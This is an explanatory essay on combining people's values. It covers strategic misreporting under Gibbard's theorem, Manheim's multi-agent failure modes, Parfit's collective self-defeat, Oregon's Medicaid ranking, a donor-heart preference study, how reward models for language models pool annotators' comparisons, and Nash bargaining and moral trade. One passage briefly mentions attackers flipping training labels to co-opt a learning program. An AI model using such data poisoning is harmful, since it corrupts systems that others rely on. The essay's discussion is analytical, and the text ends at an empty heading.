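The proof assumes a rule that nobody can manipulate. Suppose the rule picks mixed use, and Ana then changes her ranking without moving any state from below mixed use to above it. The rule must still pick mixed use, because if it switched to the resort, Ana could gain by misreporting her ranking. If her old ranking put the resort above mixed use, she would gain by reporting the new ranking while she still held the old one. If her old ranking put mixed use above the resort, so does the new one, and she would gain by continuing to report the old one.

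We can turn such a rule into a combined ranking. To compare two states, we move both to the top of everyone's ranking, keep each person's order between them, and see which one the rule picks. The result depends only on how each person orders those two states. A state that everyone prefers to another also ranks above it in the combined ranking, and the comparisons never form a cycle. By Arrow's theorem, the combined ranking must have a dictator, and the original rule always picks that person's favourite.

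The theorem guarantees only that for some set of rankings, somebody would gain from a false report, not that they will make one. Finding that report may require knowing what the others will say. Asking for scores instead of rankings doesn't avoid the problem, because Gibbard's version covers any procedure in which people's messages determine the state. Nobody gains by lying in a lottery where the council draws a resident's name and brings about that resident's favourite state. For the lake, however, every possible draw gives one of the three a 0.

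The main exception applies when the planner knows that people's preferences are single-peaked, as they might be over the number of hotel beds. Suppose Ana's ideal is 20 beds, Chloe's is 60 and Ben's is 200, and the council chooses the median, 60. If Ben reports 1,000, the median stays at 60. He can change it only by reporting fewer than 60, which lowers it further below his ideal. Ana can only raise it further above hers, and Chloe already has what she wants. If the council used the average instead, honest reports would give about 93 beds, and Ben could get his 200 by reporting 520.

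The median resists exaggeration because it doesn't depend on how far away the extreme reports are. For the same reason, it doesn't reflect how much each person has at stake. If Ben needed 150 beds to keep his livelihood and the other two would barely notice the difference, the council would still choose 60. The method also can't settle the choice among the four lake states, because the residents' preferences there aren't single-peaked.

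### Five failures among several agents

False reports are one of several ways agents can spoil each other's plans. *Multiparty Dynamics and Failure Modes for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (Manheim, 2019) describes five kinds of failure in which an agent that could have achieved its own goal does badly at it because of what other agents do. Two of the five can happen even when all the agents want the same thing.

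In *accidental steering*, several agents together change a system in a way that at least one of them didn't foresee. Manheim's example is overfishing across several regions, where each group sees only its local fish, and the whole population collapses once the total catch passes a threshold. A simple model gives every agent the same goal,

G = a + Σxᵢ while Σxᵢ ≤ T, and G = a − Σxᵢ beyond that,

where xᵢ is agent i's catch, T is the threshold and a is a constant. Suppose a is 0, T is 10, and three villages each take 4. None of them comes near the threshold alone, but the total is 12 and the goal falls to −12. In a real case, two simple pricing programs on Amazon reacted to each other until an unremarkable biology book cost tens of millions of dollars.

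*Coordination failure* occurs when agents with compatible goals get in each other's way. In Manheim's model, agents bid for a fixed resource and receive shares in proportion to their bids. Money they spend on bidding is no longer available for using the resource. If two agents start with 10 units each and both bid 4, each gets half the resource and has 6 units left. If both bid 1, each still gets half but has 9 units left. Scientists face a similar problem when competing for grants takes time they could have spent on research.

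Manheim argues that this waste can occur even if all the agents have the same goal. That seems right only if they don't know they share it, or disagree about who would use the resource best, because otherwise they have no reason to outbid each other. Manheim also cites Gibbard's 1973 paper for the claim that coordination is impossible in general, but this claim goes beyond the theorem about misreporting. If the residents all ranked the states identically, the council could pick their first choice, and nobody would gain by lying.

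The remaining failures involve an opponent. In *adversarial misalignment*, the opponent exploits gaps in another agent's model of the world. For example, some electricity markets set prices with an optimising program whose criteria are known. The owner of a power plant can schedule maintenance to shift those prices, which Manheim says Enron did legally. An opponent can also exploit ordinary measurement error. Suppose a council picks the projects that score highest in a visitor survey, and a hotel chain arranges to profit most from the kind of project that surveys overrate. By choosing high scorers, the council then favours projects that benefit the chain, even though the chain has not tampered with the survey.

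*Input spoofing and filtering* means giving an agent false evidence or hiding true evidence from it. A business can post false reviews of itself, or discourage its least satisfied customers from writing any. Ben's 10 for mixed use is another example. In *goal co-option*, the opponent directly changes the agent's objective, data or output. Attackers have done this by flipping some of the labels in a learning program's training data, and Ben could do it by altering the weights in the council's spreadsheet.

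These three usually require the agent and the planner to disagree about which states are good, since an agent who wants the same result as the planner has little reason to mislead it. But disagreement about facts can be enough. If Ana and the council both want clean water, she might hide a reassuring test result because she thinks the council would read too much into it.

Manheim traces all five failures to models that don't fully account for what other agents will do, and uses poker to explain why agents can't feasibly build a complete model. A two-player game of Texas Hold'em with limited betting has about as many possibilities, on the order of 10¹⁸, as a four-player game with no betting. The players must also work out what each bet reveals, when the other player may have made it to deceive them. This argument gives reason to think some failures are likely, but it can't be used to estimate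 how often or how badly agents will fail. The list of failures may also need revision, since an earlier post, *(Some?) Possible Multi-Agent Goodhart Interactions*, presents it more tentatively and leaves open whether it is complete and whether the categories overlap.

### Parents who favour their own children

Agents can also defeat their own aims even when they understand each other perfectly and nobody deceives anyone. Derek Parfit studied such cases in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). One resembles Regan's case of the two fathers, but the parents can fail even if they care only about their own children. They can't communicate, and each can give their own child a benefit of 1 or the other's child a benefit of 2. The table shows what the first parent's child gets, then what the second's gets.

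| | Second parent helps own child | Second parent helps the other child |
|---|---|---|
| First parent helps own child | 1, 1 | 3, 0 |
| First parent helps the other child | 0, 3 | 2, 2 |

Each parent can make their own child better off by 1 by helping that child, whatever the other parent does. If both parents do this, each child gets 1, although each could have had 2.

Parfit calls a theory *directly collectively self-defeating* when it is certain that, if everyone successfully follows it, they will achieve the aims it gives each of them less well than if nobody had followed it. Ordinary morality seems to have this defect, because it requires parents to give priority to their own children. So does the theory that each person should pursue his or her own interests. Adams (1989), in *Should Ethics Be More Impersonal?*, explains that Parfit considers the defect serious only for morality. A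 theory of self-interest is meant to guide individuals, and it doesn't imply that everyone would do well if all followed it. Morality, in Parfit's view, is "essentially a collective code", so it should work when everybody follows it.

Parfit therefore proposes revising moral rules that are self-defeating. Under the revision, people should ideally all do what better achieves everyone's aims. Since some may not, each person should do their part if at least k people will, where k is the size of the smallest group whose members all achieve their own aims better by cooperating than if nobody had cooperated.

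For example, suppose ten families fish the lake to feed their children. A family that limits its catch loses 3 units of food for its own children but, by letting the stock recover, gives every family's children 1 unit. This leaves its own children 2 units worse off, whatever the others do. If all ten limit their catch, each family's children gain 7 units. If only three do, their children gain nothing overall, and if four do, their children gain 1. Here k is 4, and under Parfit's revised rule, a family should limit its catch if at least three others will.

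### Does self-defeat count against agent-relative aims?

Arthur Kuflik replied that ordinary morality doesn't need the revision, because it already requires the families to try to agree on limits and already condemns a family that fishes freely while others hold back. Adams reports that Parfit later accepted this point. If Kuflik is right, Parfit's cases are an objection to a simplified theory that contains only the duty to favour one's own.

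Adams also points out that the argument covers few disputes. It applies only when everyone's children, friends or clients would be better off if nobody favoured their own. In many hard cases, including the choice among the four lake states, some would gain and others would lose.

Parfit treats a parent's aim as an outcome, either that the child does well or that the parent helps the child. Another reply, from Adams, is that many moral aims are instead aims to act in a certain way now. A doctor may aim to do the best for the patient in the room, even if neglecting that patient would earn money for equipment that would help later patients more. The doctor knows that this view may lead to worse results overall, even by the standard of helping patients, so showing that it does would not prove that the view fails in its own terms.

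Adams also doubts that we should judge a moral code by what would happen if everybody followed it perfectly, since nobody expects that. If a code is for people to teach and encourage in public, then the results of teaching it matter, and these may differ from the results of everybody following it perfectly. This reply leaves Parfit a weaker but still useful test of whether another code that people could realistically adopt would serve their aims better.

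The problem is harder to dismiss for those who combine agent-relative value with consequentialism, because they do judge acts by outcomes. Andrew Forcehimes and Luke Semrau illustrate it with Charlie and Debbie, who will each kill three children if left untreated. Each has a drug that can either reduce their own killings by one or reduce the other's by two. If each person's overriding aim is to minimise their own killings, both will treat themselves and each will kill two children. If they had treated each other, each would have killed one. Forcehimes and Semrau argue that no acceptable theory can forbid everyone from acting in a way that would give everyone a preferable outcome.

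Hammerton (2020), in *Agent-Relative Consequentialism and Collective Self-Defeat*, replies that this is essentially Parfit's problem and that Parfit's solution still works. A consequentialist theory can't simply add a rule about cooperation, because its only rule is to bring about the best outcome. Hammerton therefore revises each agent's ranking so that any outcome in which that agent is one of at least k cooperators is better than any outcome in which he or she isn't. Each parent then ranks the outcome in which both children get 2 above the one in which their own child gets 3.

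Hammerton anticipates the complaint that this repair is ad hoc, and answers that moral theories have wrongly ignored the effects of what people do together. This explains why the parents should cooperate, but not why cooperating is the best outcome relative to each parent, when each one's child would do better if the other parent alone helped. Schroeder's objection to rankings designed to give the right verdicts applies here too.

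The revised rankings also don't guarantee that the parents will cooperate. If each parent expects the other not to cooperate, neither expects their own help to result in mutual cooperation, so each does best to favour their own child. Both children then get 1, as before. The parents now agree that mutual help is the best outcome, but each still depends on the other to help.

### When everyone shares one evaluation

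Regan had already examined this kind of difficulty in *Utilitarianism and Co-operation* (1980), using two agents, Whiff and Poof, who agree about everything. Each has a button, and neither can influence the other. The world is worth 10 if both push, 6 if neither pushes, and 0 if only one pushes. This case is central to Baum's (2025) *Doing Wrong with Others*, a dissertation at TU Dortmund.

Suppose neither pushes. Given what Poof did, Whiff would have made things worse by pushing, and the same is true of Poof. By the usual consequentialist standard, both acted rightly, yet together they produced 6 when they could have produced 10. Both would also have acted rightly if both had pushed, so following the standard doesn't guarantee the worse result. The case therefore falls outside Parfit's definition of self-defeat, even though the agents agree about which outcomes are better and still didn't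 get the one they both want.

Regan concluded that a theory can't solve the problem if it judges agents only by the acts they perform, but Baum argues that such a theory can. If Whiff acts before Poof's choice is settled, the immediate consequence of his act is the choice it leaves for Poof. Poof chooses between outcomes worth 10 and 0 if Whiff pushes, and between outcomes worth 0 and 6 if he doesn't. The usual standard can't rank these two consequences, because it scores only final outcomes.

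Baum fills the gap with probabilities. We look for the probabilities with which the agents should act to make the expected value of the result as high as possible, and each agent acts rightly by following his or her part. If Whiff pushes with probability p and Poof with probability q, the expected value is

10pq + 6(1 − p)(1 − q).

This is highest, at 10, when both p and q are 1. Both should therefore push, and if neither does, both have acted wrongly. Baum calls the resulting family of theories *Multi-Agent Consequentialism*.

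Probabilities matter more when the agents should do different things. In another of Baum's cases, a sailor called Clumsy is drowning. One of his two shipmates should jump in while the other fetches a buoy. If both fetch the buoy, Clumsy drowns, and if both jump, all three die. The shipmates are in identical positions, so a theory based only on outcomes must prescribe the same thing for both. Suppose a rescue scores 3, Clumsy's death scores −3, and three deaths score −9. Each shipmate should then jump with probability 1/3. They save Clumsy with probability 4/9, lose only him with probability 4/9, and all die with probability 1/9. The expected score is −1, compared with −3 if both always fetch the buoy.

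Baum accepts that the rule will sometimes produce the worst result, because it does better on average. A more serious problem is that each agent's part is judged by what the others ought to do, even when they are unlikely to do it. If Whiff and Poof choose at the same moment and Poof isn't going to push, the rule still requires Whiff to push, and they get 0 instead of 6. Baum suggests that later versions could allow for agents who don't act rightly.

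### Can the solution extend to agents who disagree?

Baum's formula uses one valuation function for all agents. The simplest extension would let each agent use their own. In Parfit's case, the best pattern for the first parent is for both parents to help the first parent's child, so the first parent's part in it is to favour their own child. The second parent reasons in the same way, and each child gets 1. The extension brings back the original problem because each parent's plan relies on help that the other has no reason to give.

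Planning separately can do even more damage when the agents barely disagree. Suppose Whiff scores the result at 10 if both push and 9.9 if neither does, while Poof scores it at 9.9 if both push and 10 if neither does. Both score it at 0 if only one pushes. If each follows the pattern they like best, Whiff pushes, Poof doesn't, and both end up with 0, though either pattern would have given each of them at least 9.9.

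If Whiff and Poof maximise a combined objective instead, equal weights give both patterns a total of 19.9, so the objective doesn't determine which to follow. Any slightly unequal positive weights break the tie and give each agent at least 9.9. It matters far more that the agents use the same weights than which weights they use.

The parents have to choose the weights more carefully. Let the first parent's child have weight w and the other child weight 1 − w. The first parent should help the other child if 2(1 − w) is greater than w, so if w is below two thirds. The second parent should help the first parent's child if 2w is greater than 1 − w, so if w is above one third. Between these limits, each parent helps the other's child and each child gets 2. If w is above two thirds, both parents help the first parent's child, who gets 3 while the other gets nothing.

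Either parent might therefore try to shift the weights by misreporting. If one parent claims that every benefit to her child is worth three times its true value, and the other parent is honest, her child in effect has three quarters of the weight. Her child then gets 3 and the other child gets 0. If both parents exaggerate equally, the exaggerations cancel out and each child gets 2 after all.

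## What has happened when evaluations were combined in practice?

The lake council had three people's scores for four states. In 1990 Oregon tried to rank hundreds of medical treatments using ratings from about a thousand residents, but had to abandon its first ranking. A 2026 study averages the values of 26 people to design rules for allocating donor hearts. Developers of language models pool many people's comparisons without choosing a rule for combining them, though their training method contains one.

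### Oregon ranks its treatments

Oregon wanted to extend Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes, to about 118,000 more residents. To afford this, it planned to rank treatments by importance and pay only for those above a line set by the budget. The Oregon Health Services Commission's *Prioritization of Health Services* (1991) describes how the commission gathered residents' values through public hearings, community meetings and a telephone survey.

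For the survey that supplied the numbers, interviewers made about 4,500 calls in early 1990 and completed 1,001 interviews (US Office of Technology Assessment, 1992, *Oregon's Survey of Public Health-State Preferences*). Respondents rated 6 limitations and 23 symptoms from 0 (as bad as death) to 100 (good health), imagining each problem as permanent. For almost every symptom, the commission subtracted each respondent's rating of the symptom from that person's rating of the best state, divided by 100, and averaged the results. Someone who rated the best state at 90 and trouble talking at 72 contributed a loss of 0.18. For the limitations, the commission mostly compared ratings of different combinations of problems. The average losses ranged from 0.046 for being unable to drive or use public transport to 0.560 for being confined to bed or to a wheelchair controlled by somebody else.

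Clinicians described patients' conditions in the same terms, which let the commission estimate how much each treatment would improve a patient's life and for how long. Its first method ranked treatments by

cost ÷ (improvement × years it lasts),

with the lowest cost per unit of benefit at the top. Hadorn, in *Oregon Priority Setting Process*, quotes the standard claim for this procedure, that it yields the greatest expected health benefit a budget can buy.

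The resulting list ranked surgery for two potentially fatal conditions, appendicitis and ectopic pregnancy, about the same as dental caps for teeth with exposed or nearly exposed pulp. The commissioners found such rankings counterintuitive and stopped using cost-effectiveness as the sole basis of the list.

### Errors of data and conflicts of value

Some critics blamed poor measurement, and much in the survey supported them. One question described somebody who had to stay in a hospital or nursing home, was confined to a bed or wheelchair, needed help to eat, and lost consciousness from seizures or coma. Later questions removed one problem at a time until only the bed or wheelchair was left, and the commission treated each change in the rating as the weight of the problem removed. Loss of consciousness was therefore measured only as an extra burden on somebody who already had the other three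 problems, and it got a weight of 0.114. Confinement to a bed or wheelchair was compared directly with the best state and got 0.560. An earlier survey in San Diego, which asked its questions differently, had produced almost the reverse, with 0.407 for loss of consciousness and 0.077 for confinement.

Thirty-eight percent of respondents also contradicted themselves at least once, for example by rating an earache above the best possible health, and eight people rated the best state below the worst. The commission kept every answer. Removing the respondents who contradicted themselves would have excluded half of those at or below the poverty line but only 37 percent of those with higher incomes, giving poor residents less influence over a list meant for people on low incomes.

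The Office of Technology Assessment tested the effect of correcting the contradictions. Forty-nine treatments, about 7 percent, moved by ten lines or more, and none gained or lost coverage. But the test used the commission's revised method, in which the survey mattered less, and it kept the questions that removed one problem at a time, so we can't tell from it how much the first list would have changed with better data.

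David Hadorn, one of the commission's expert advisers, argued in 1991 that better data would not have saved its cost-effectiveness ranking. People feel a duty to rescue anyone whose life is in danger, and cost-effectiveness gives that duty no weight. Suppose, using invented figures, that an operation for appendicitis costs \$5,000 and gives the patient 50 healthy years, while a dental cap costs \$40 and brings a benefit equal to 0.4 healthy years. Both cost \$100 per healthy year, so the formula ranks them equally. The price of one operation would pay for 125 caps, which would provide the same 50 healthy years in total. Most people would still choose to operate first, even if every figure were exact.

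Residents could give identical ratings and still all object to the list, because the survey asked how bad a condition would be for the person living with it, while the commission used the answers to decide who should be treated first. A defender of the formula could reply that the duty to rescue favours patients in dramatic need over a larger total benefit. That may be right, but it is an argument for overruling the residents' judgement, so the defender can't also claim that the formula follows it.

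The residents disagreed about how bad the conditions were. For some conditions, the standard deviation of individual ratings was close to 0.30 on a scale from 0 to 1. The Office of Technology Assessment points out that an average of 0.5 for life in a wheelchair could come from a unanimous group, or from one in which half the people think it is as bad as death and half think it is as good as perfect health. Ratings often varied with people's age and whether they had experienced the condition. The federal government refused to approve the plan in 1992 on the ground that it conflicted with the Americans with Disabilities Act. Any survey that asks the general public how bad it is to live with a disability is open to that objection, and surveying more of the same public would not resolve it.

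### How the commission revised the list

For the 1991 list, the commission sorted treatments into categories and ranked the categories. Treatments that prevent death and lead to full recovery came first, then maternity care, then treatments that prevent death without full recovery. The commission ordered the treatments within each category by net benefit, then moved some by hand. Dixon and Welch (1991), in *Priority setting*, count 714 condition-treatment pairs on the finished list.

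The commissioners no longer ranked life-saving treatments against dental caps by cost. But the Office of Technology Assessment found that net benefit, the part that used the residents' survey ratings, had little effect on the order. The commissioners protected the duty to rescue by relying less on those ratings and more on their own judgement, informed by the public meetings.

The state put the list into effect in February 1994 and later turned more of these judgements into a formula. According to the *2006 Biennial Review of the Prioritized List*, a treatment earned points for its effects on healthy life years, suffering, the wider population and vulnerable groups. The reviewers multiplied the total by the treatment's effectiveness and the need for the service, and used cost only to break ties. The State of Oregon's *Prioritized List Overview* describes a list of 660 lines, of which Medicaid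 covers the first 469.

### Averaging values for donor hearts

*Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues, 2026) avoids the mismatch in Oregon's survey by asking people directly about the results the planner will optimise. Each question showed two sets of yearly results for the whole US heart transplant system, and participants chose one or said it was too close to call. An algorithm used each answer to narrow down the weights the person could be placing on six measures, then chose the next question.

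Twenty-six people finished, after about 40 questions on average, and another 22 gave up early. The researchers recruited from academic communities, and 14 of the 26 had doctorates. The published demographics cover age, education, ethnicity and region, but not whether anyone had waited for a heart transplant. On ten further questions, each person's estimated weights predicted about 76 percent of the answers.

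The researchers averaged the weights and trained a program to allocate hearts accordingly, using records from January to March 2019. They then simulated the rest of that year under three policies: the current rules, a policy that always picks the patient predicted to gain the most life years, and their own.

| Measure | Average weight | Standard deviation | Current rules | Life years only | Optimised policy |
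|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Life years gained per heart | 0.37 | 0.17 | 4.53 | 10.21 | 10.10 |
| One-year survival without a transplant | 0.28 | 0.20 | 87.3% | 87.4% | 87.4% |
| Transplant within a year | 0.12 | 0.09 | 45.4% | 47.8% | 47.5% |
| Transplant rate, poorer communities | 0.09 | 0.08 | 58.8% | 60.8% | 66.2% |
| Transplant rate, patients who are hard to match | 0.10 | 0.16 | 58.5% | 56.2% | 59.5% |
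| Miles travelled per heart | 0.04 | 0.04 | 610 | 745 | 731 |
| Combined score | | | 0.308 | 0.430 | 0.441 |

A planner who knew in advance which hearts and patients would arrive could have scored 0.466. The current rules reach 66 percent of that score, and the optimised policy reaches 95 percent. These percentages measure success by the participants' average weights, which may not match any one participant's own.

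The participants' disagreements hardly affect the comparison with the current rules. The optimised policy does better on every measure except distance, so only someone who cared unusually strongly about distance would prefer the current rules. About nine tenths of the improvement in the combined score comes from life years. Some of that gain may not be real, because the simulation estimates life years from transplants that never took place, and a policy that selects patients with high predictions will also tend to select those whose predictions are too high.

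The weights matter more in choosing between the two new policies. Maximising life years alone reaches 92 percent of the best possible score, but it leaves patients who are hard to match worse off than the current rules do. Participants differed most, relative to the average, over how much weight to give these patients. The mean weight was 0.10 and the standard deviation was larger, which suggests that a few people gave these patients a great deal of weight and most gave them very little, so the mean probably describes neither group.

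### What the normalisation assumes

Zilberstein and colleagues had to put everyone's weights on a common scale before averaging them, which they acknowledge requires a choice. They report weights that add up to 1, but their averaging formula uses weights whose squares add up to 1. If one participant cares only about life years and another cares equally about life years and the transplant rate for poorer communities, averaging gives life years 75% of the total weight on the first scale and about 71% on the second.

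- If each person's weights add up to 1, the averages are 0.75 for life years and 0.25 for the transplant rate, a ratio of 3 to 1.
- If the squares add up to 1, the second person's weights are about 0.71 each. The averages are then about 0.85 and 0.35, a ratio of about 2.4 to 1.

A policy that gives up one point on life years to gain 2.7 on the transplant rate would fail under the first method and pass under the second. Squaring gives more influence to people who care about several things at once, which is hard to justify. Both methods also treat everyone's stakes as equal, as common scaling did for the lake, so a patient who will die without a heart has the same influence as a professor with a mild interest in the subject.

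Another weakness of the percentages is that they depend on where each scale starts. The scale for life years runs from 5 to 22. If it started at 0 and each year kept the same value, every policy would gain about 0.11 points. The current rules would then reach 73 percent of the best possible score instead of 66 percent, although nobody's preferences had changed. The differences between the policies' scores would stay the same, so they are a safer guide.

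### One reward model for many people

Developers often train language models on human comparisons. Annotators see two answers to the same question and choose the better one. The developers fit a reward model to these choices, then train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. In the usual version, the probability that an annotator prefers answer x to answer y is

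1 / (1 + e^−(r(x) − r(y))),

where r is the reward. The formula has no term for who made the comparison, so it treats all the annotators as one person who sometimes hesitates.

If the annotators disagree, fitting r combines their evaluations. When every pair of answers is compared equally often, the best-fitting r ranks answers by how many comparisons they win, which is the ranking the Borda count gives. This is because the best fit predicts exactly as many wins for each answer as it actually had, and an answer with a higher reward has a higher predicted chance of beating every other answer, so it must have more wins in total. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell showed this in *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023).

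In the table's invented example, 100 annotators score three answers from 0 to 10 and always choose the one they score higher.

| | Answer A | Answer B | Answer C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55 people | 6 | 5 | 0 |
| 35 people | 1 | 10 | 0 |
| 10 people | 0 | 5 | 10 |
| Average score | 3.65 | 6.75 | 1.00 |
| Other answers beaten, per person | 1.45 | 1.35 | 0.20 |
| Fitted reward, with C at 0 | 2.29 | 2.12 | 0 |

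The reward model puts A slightly ahead of B, although B's average score is nearly twice as high. Each choice counts the same, even though the 55 people who prefer A would lose one point if they got B and the 35 who prefer B would lose nine if they got A.

The ranking also depends on which answers the developers include. Suppose they add a near-copy of B that everyone places just below B. B now beats 2.35 other answers per person and A beats 2.00, so B comes first even though nobody has changed their mind about A and B.

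### How much welfare can pooling lose?

Real annotators hesitate, and their hesitation carries some of the missing information. Suppose each person chooses x over y with probability

1 / (1 + e^−β(u(x) − u(y))),

where u is that person's utility, from 0 to 1, and β measures how closely choices follow utility. When β is small, this probability is roughly ½ + (β/4)(u(x) − u(y)). Averaging over people then gives ½ plus β/4 times the difference in average utility, so the pooled comparisons rank answers correctly. When β is large, people almost always choose the answer they prefer, however slight the preference, and the comparisons reveal little except the order.

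*Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) uses this model to study a training method's *distortion*, which is the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average utility to the average utility the method delivers. In the table above, the ratio for the chosen answer is 6.75 / 3.65, or about 1.8.

A case with two answers shows how the ratio can grow with β. Let β be 10. Ten people in a hundred value B at 1 and A at 0, while the other ninety value A at 0.0225 and B at 0. The ninety choose A only about 56 percent of the time, but that is enough for A to win just over half of all comparisons. B's average utility is 0.1 and A's is about 0.02. A method that follows the majority picks A, which lowers average utility by a factor of nearly 5, or β/2.

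Gölz and colleagues prove that no method based on such comparisons can guarantee a distortion much lower than β/2. Nash learning from human feedback, which looks for a mixture of answers that no other mixture beats in pairwise comparisons, guarantees about β/2. The standard method with a reward model can have a distortion of about β or more. Developers usually also penalise the language model for moving far from its starting version. With this penalty, the standard method's distortion can grow exponentially with β or have no limit, depending on which pairs the annotators compare.

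The theorems change the practical question from whether one reward model can represent everyone to how badly a given method can fail. They concern worst cases, so they don't measure how much average utility any existing chatbot has lost. They also assume that utilities can be compared between people, since otherwise the average would be meaningless.

### How far the comparison goes

All three methods gave people equal standing by limiting the scale on which they could answer. Oregon's respondents had 100 points between death and good health, each transplant participant's weights added up to the same total, and each annotator's choice counts as one comparison. None of the methods measured how much each person had at stake. The equality is only partial for language models, because an annotator who makes a thousand comparisons has a thousand times the influence of an annotator who makes one.

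The people who supplied the evaluations were also often not the people affected by the result. Oregon surveyed the whole state for a list that applied mainly to residents on low incomes. This mismatch may have done little harm, because the Office of Technology Assessment found that neither poverty nor Medicaid membership affected the ratings once it controlled for other factors. But people who had experienced a condition often rated it differently, so a sample can match the affected population in income and still misrepresent its views.

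The cases differ in how easily people can notice a mistake. Anyone could read Oregon's list and see appendicitis next to dental caps, and the commissioners could move an item by hand. Readers of the transplant study can inspect its six weights and a page of results. A reward model can score any text, so nobody can read its full ranking, and a wrongly scored answer may go unnoticed until the language model produces it.

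The failures also have different causes. If all the annotators had the same utilities, the reward model could recover their shared ranking and the distortion would disappear. But Oregon's first list could have failed even if every resident had given the same ratings, because the formula would still have weighed 125 dental caps against a life.

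## What can a planner do other than maximise one combined score?

Oregon's commissioners dropped their first formula because it let enough small benefits outweigh a life. Any planner that adds up scores can reach such results. In the lake example, the planner leaves Ben with a score of 0 because that makes the total 18 instead of 17. The planner could combine the scores differently, let the residents trade, or search less hard for the highest total. It could also accept limits that it won't break for any total, however high.

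### Multiplying gains and raising the lowest score

In 1950 the mathematician John Nash proposed a rule for how two people should divide the benefits of an agreement. It picks the agreement with the largest product of gains over the *no-agreement point*, which is what each person gets if the talks fail. If each resident would get 0 without an agreement, the product for mixed use is 7 × 5 × 5 = 175. Every other state gives somebody a 0, so its product is 0 and the rule picks mixed use.

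Nash derived the rule from four axioms:

- Pareto efficiency: no available agreement is better for one person and at least as good for everyone else.
- Symmetry: if the situation looks the same from both sides, both people gain equally.
- Scale invariance: changing the unit or the zero of one person's utility scale doesn't change the agreement.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: if some options disappear but the chosen agreement is still available, it remains the choice. (Arrow's condition of the same name is different.)

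Only the product rule satisfies all four conditions, and it extends to three or more people who must all agree. Nash's proof also allows lotteries between states. The best lottery for the lake gives mixed use about a 98 percent chance and the protected lake about 2 percent, but it raises the product only from 175 to about 175.05.

Scale invariance means that the planner doesn't need to know whether a point for Ben equals a point for Chloe. Doubling Ben's scores changes the option with the highest sum to the resort. It also doubles every product, so mixed use still has the highest product and remains the choice under Nash's rule.

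*Maximin*, the rule of making the worst-off person as well off as possible, also picks mixed use. Unlike Nash's rule, it requires comparing how well off different people are, and it gives the worst-off person absolute priority. If one state gives the residents 10, 10 and 5, and another gives each of them 5.1, maximin picks the second. Nash's rule picks the first, because multiplying the residents' numbers gives 500 for the first state and about 133 for the second.

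Both rules still maximise a single number. Ranking states by the product of gains is the same as ranking them by the sum of the gains' logarithms, so Nash's rule has diminishing returns. This protects people from ending up with nothing, but only if the rule counts them. Without Chloe's scores, the resort beats mixed use by 60 to 35. Without Ana's, the fish farm wins by 30 to 25, and without Ben's, the protected lake wins by 80 to 35. Each time, the resident left out scores the winner 0, as with the plain sum.

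A deeper problem is where to set the no-agreement point. No state gives all three residents a 0, so 0 may not be what they would get if the talks failed. Suppose the council would then draw a resident's name and bring about that person's favourite state. Ana would expect about 5.3 from the draw, Ben 4.3 and Chloe 6, so Chloe would refuse mixed use. If Ben could build his resort without anyone's permission, he could get 10 on his own, and no agreement could give him more.

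The rule also rewards people for being able to do harm. Suppose Ana and Ben divide 100 units of shore, each unit is worth one point to either of them, and both get nothing if they fail to agree. The product is highest when each gets 50. Now suppose Ben could respond to failed talks by polluting the water, which would cost Ana 40 points and himself 10. If x is Ana's share, the product of gains becomes

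(x + 40) × (110 − x),

which is highest when x is 35. Ben now gets 65 units, 15 more than before, without polluting anything.

This may be a reasonable prediction of how Ana and Ben would bargain, but it doesn't show that Ben deserves the extra shore. A planner could ignore threats when it sets the no-agreement point. It would then have to decide what each person is entitled to without an agreement, which Nash's axioms don't determine.

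### Trade between people who want different things

People who value different things can sometimes each get most of what they want. In *Gains from Trade through Compromise*, Tomasik (2013) imagines two equally powerful movements competing to control the future. Deep ecologists want to preserve ecosystems as they are, while animal welfarists want to end the suffering of wild animals, even if that means removing most habitats. Each side scores victory at 100 and defeat at 0, so each expects 50 from a fight.

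The two sides could instead agree to remove 60 percent of the suffering animals, starting with the insects that the ecologists care about least, and to keep some members of every species. If each side values this compromise at 60, both do better than by fighting. They gain even if neither cares about the other's goals, because each gives up what it values least.

Forethought calls such exchanges *moral trade* and considers them a more promising route to a very good future than waiting for everyone to agree. For example, people with ordinary values might shape the Milky Way while total utilitarians, who want as much well-being as possible, use the other galaxies within reach. Both groups could then consider the future nearly as good as possible. Groups can also share the same resources by creating what Forethought calls a "hybrid good". If one group values only bliss and another mainly values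 wisdom, they could build a society of people who are both blissful and wise.

A similar trade might be possible at the lake. If Chloe cares mostly about her mornings and Ben earns most of his money from dinner guests, a hotel that bans motorboats before noon could suit them both. The planner's original four states didn't include this option.

People with similar values can sometimes gain less from trading with each other than people with different values. In one of Forethought's examples, two people both think worship matters more than anything but worship different gods. Each might gain more by trading with an environmentalist than with the other, since no single act of worship would satisfy both. Trade also offers little to groups with linear values who want to fill the universe with different things. Forethought suggests that such values may become more common as people get richer, because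 people who already have plenty may turn to things they never tire of.

Some agents would prefer fighting to compromise. Tomasik imagines one that values a happy brain at the square of its size. Half of the available matter M would be worth M²/4 to this agent, while a 50 percent chance of all of it would be worth M²/2. Agents with ordinary values may also refuse a good compromise if they are overconfident. If the ecologists and the welfarists each think they have a 70 percent chance of winning, both will turn down a deal worth 60.

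The terms of a trade depend on each side's power. Tomasik gives an example in which the ecologists get 100 − x²/100 when the welfarists get x. If both sides have an equal chance of winning a fight, Nash's rule gives the welfarists about 61 and the ecologists about 63. If the ecologists have an 80 percent chance, the welfarists get about 33 and the ecologists about 89. Tomasik finds this dependence on power unwelcome but sees no way to avoid it. Agents who can't bargain depend on others who care about them. Forethought hopes that a minority who care about digital minds could persuade everyone else to treat those minds well while giving up little in return.

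Extortion could destroy these gains. In Forethought's example, Bob cares a great deal about animals and Alice doesn't, so she threatens to mistreat many of them unless he hands over some of his resources. Whether or not he complies, Bob will probably think the world would have been better without her. Alice gains by making it worse for Bob to refuse, rather than by offering him something he wants, as she would in an ordinary trade.

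Carrying out even a few threats could do enormous damage. Suppose that, by Bob's evaluation, a unit of resources can do 100 times as much harm as good. If 1 percent of all resources goes to carrying out threats and the other 99 percent to what he values most, his total is 99 − 100 = −1. People with scruples might also lose most of their resources to extortion, even if no one carries out a threat.

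A law against extortion would help, but Forethought doubts that every group would accept one or that it would last. Forethought doesn't establish how common threats would be, and says it hasn't studied the problem in depth. It also says few people write about the problem publicly because doing so might encourage threats.

### Stopping when things get worse

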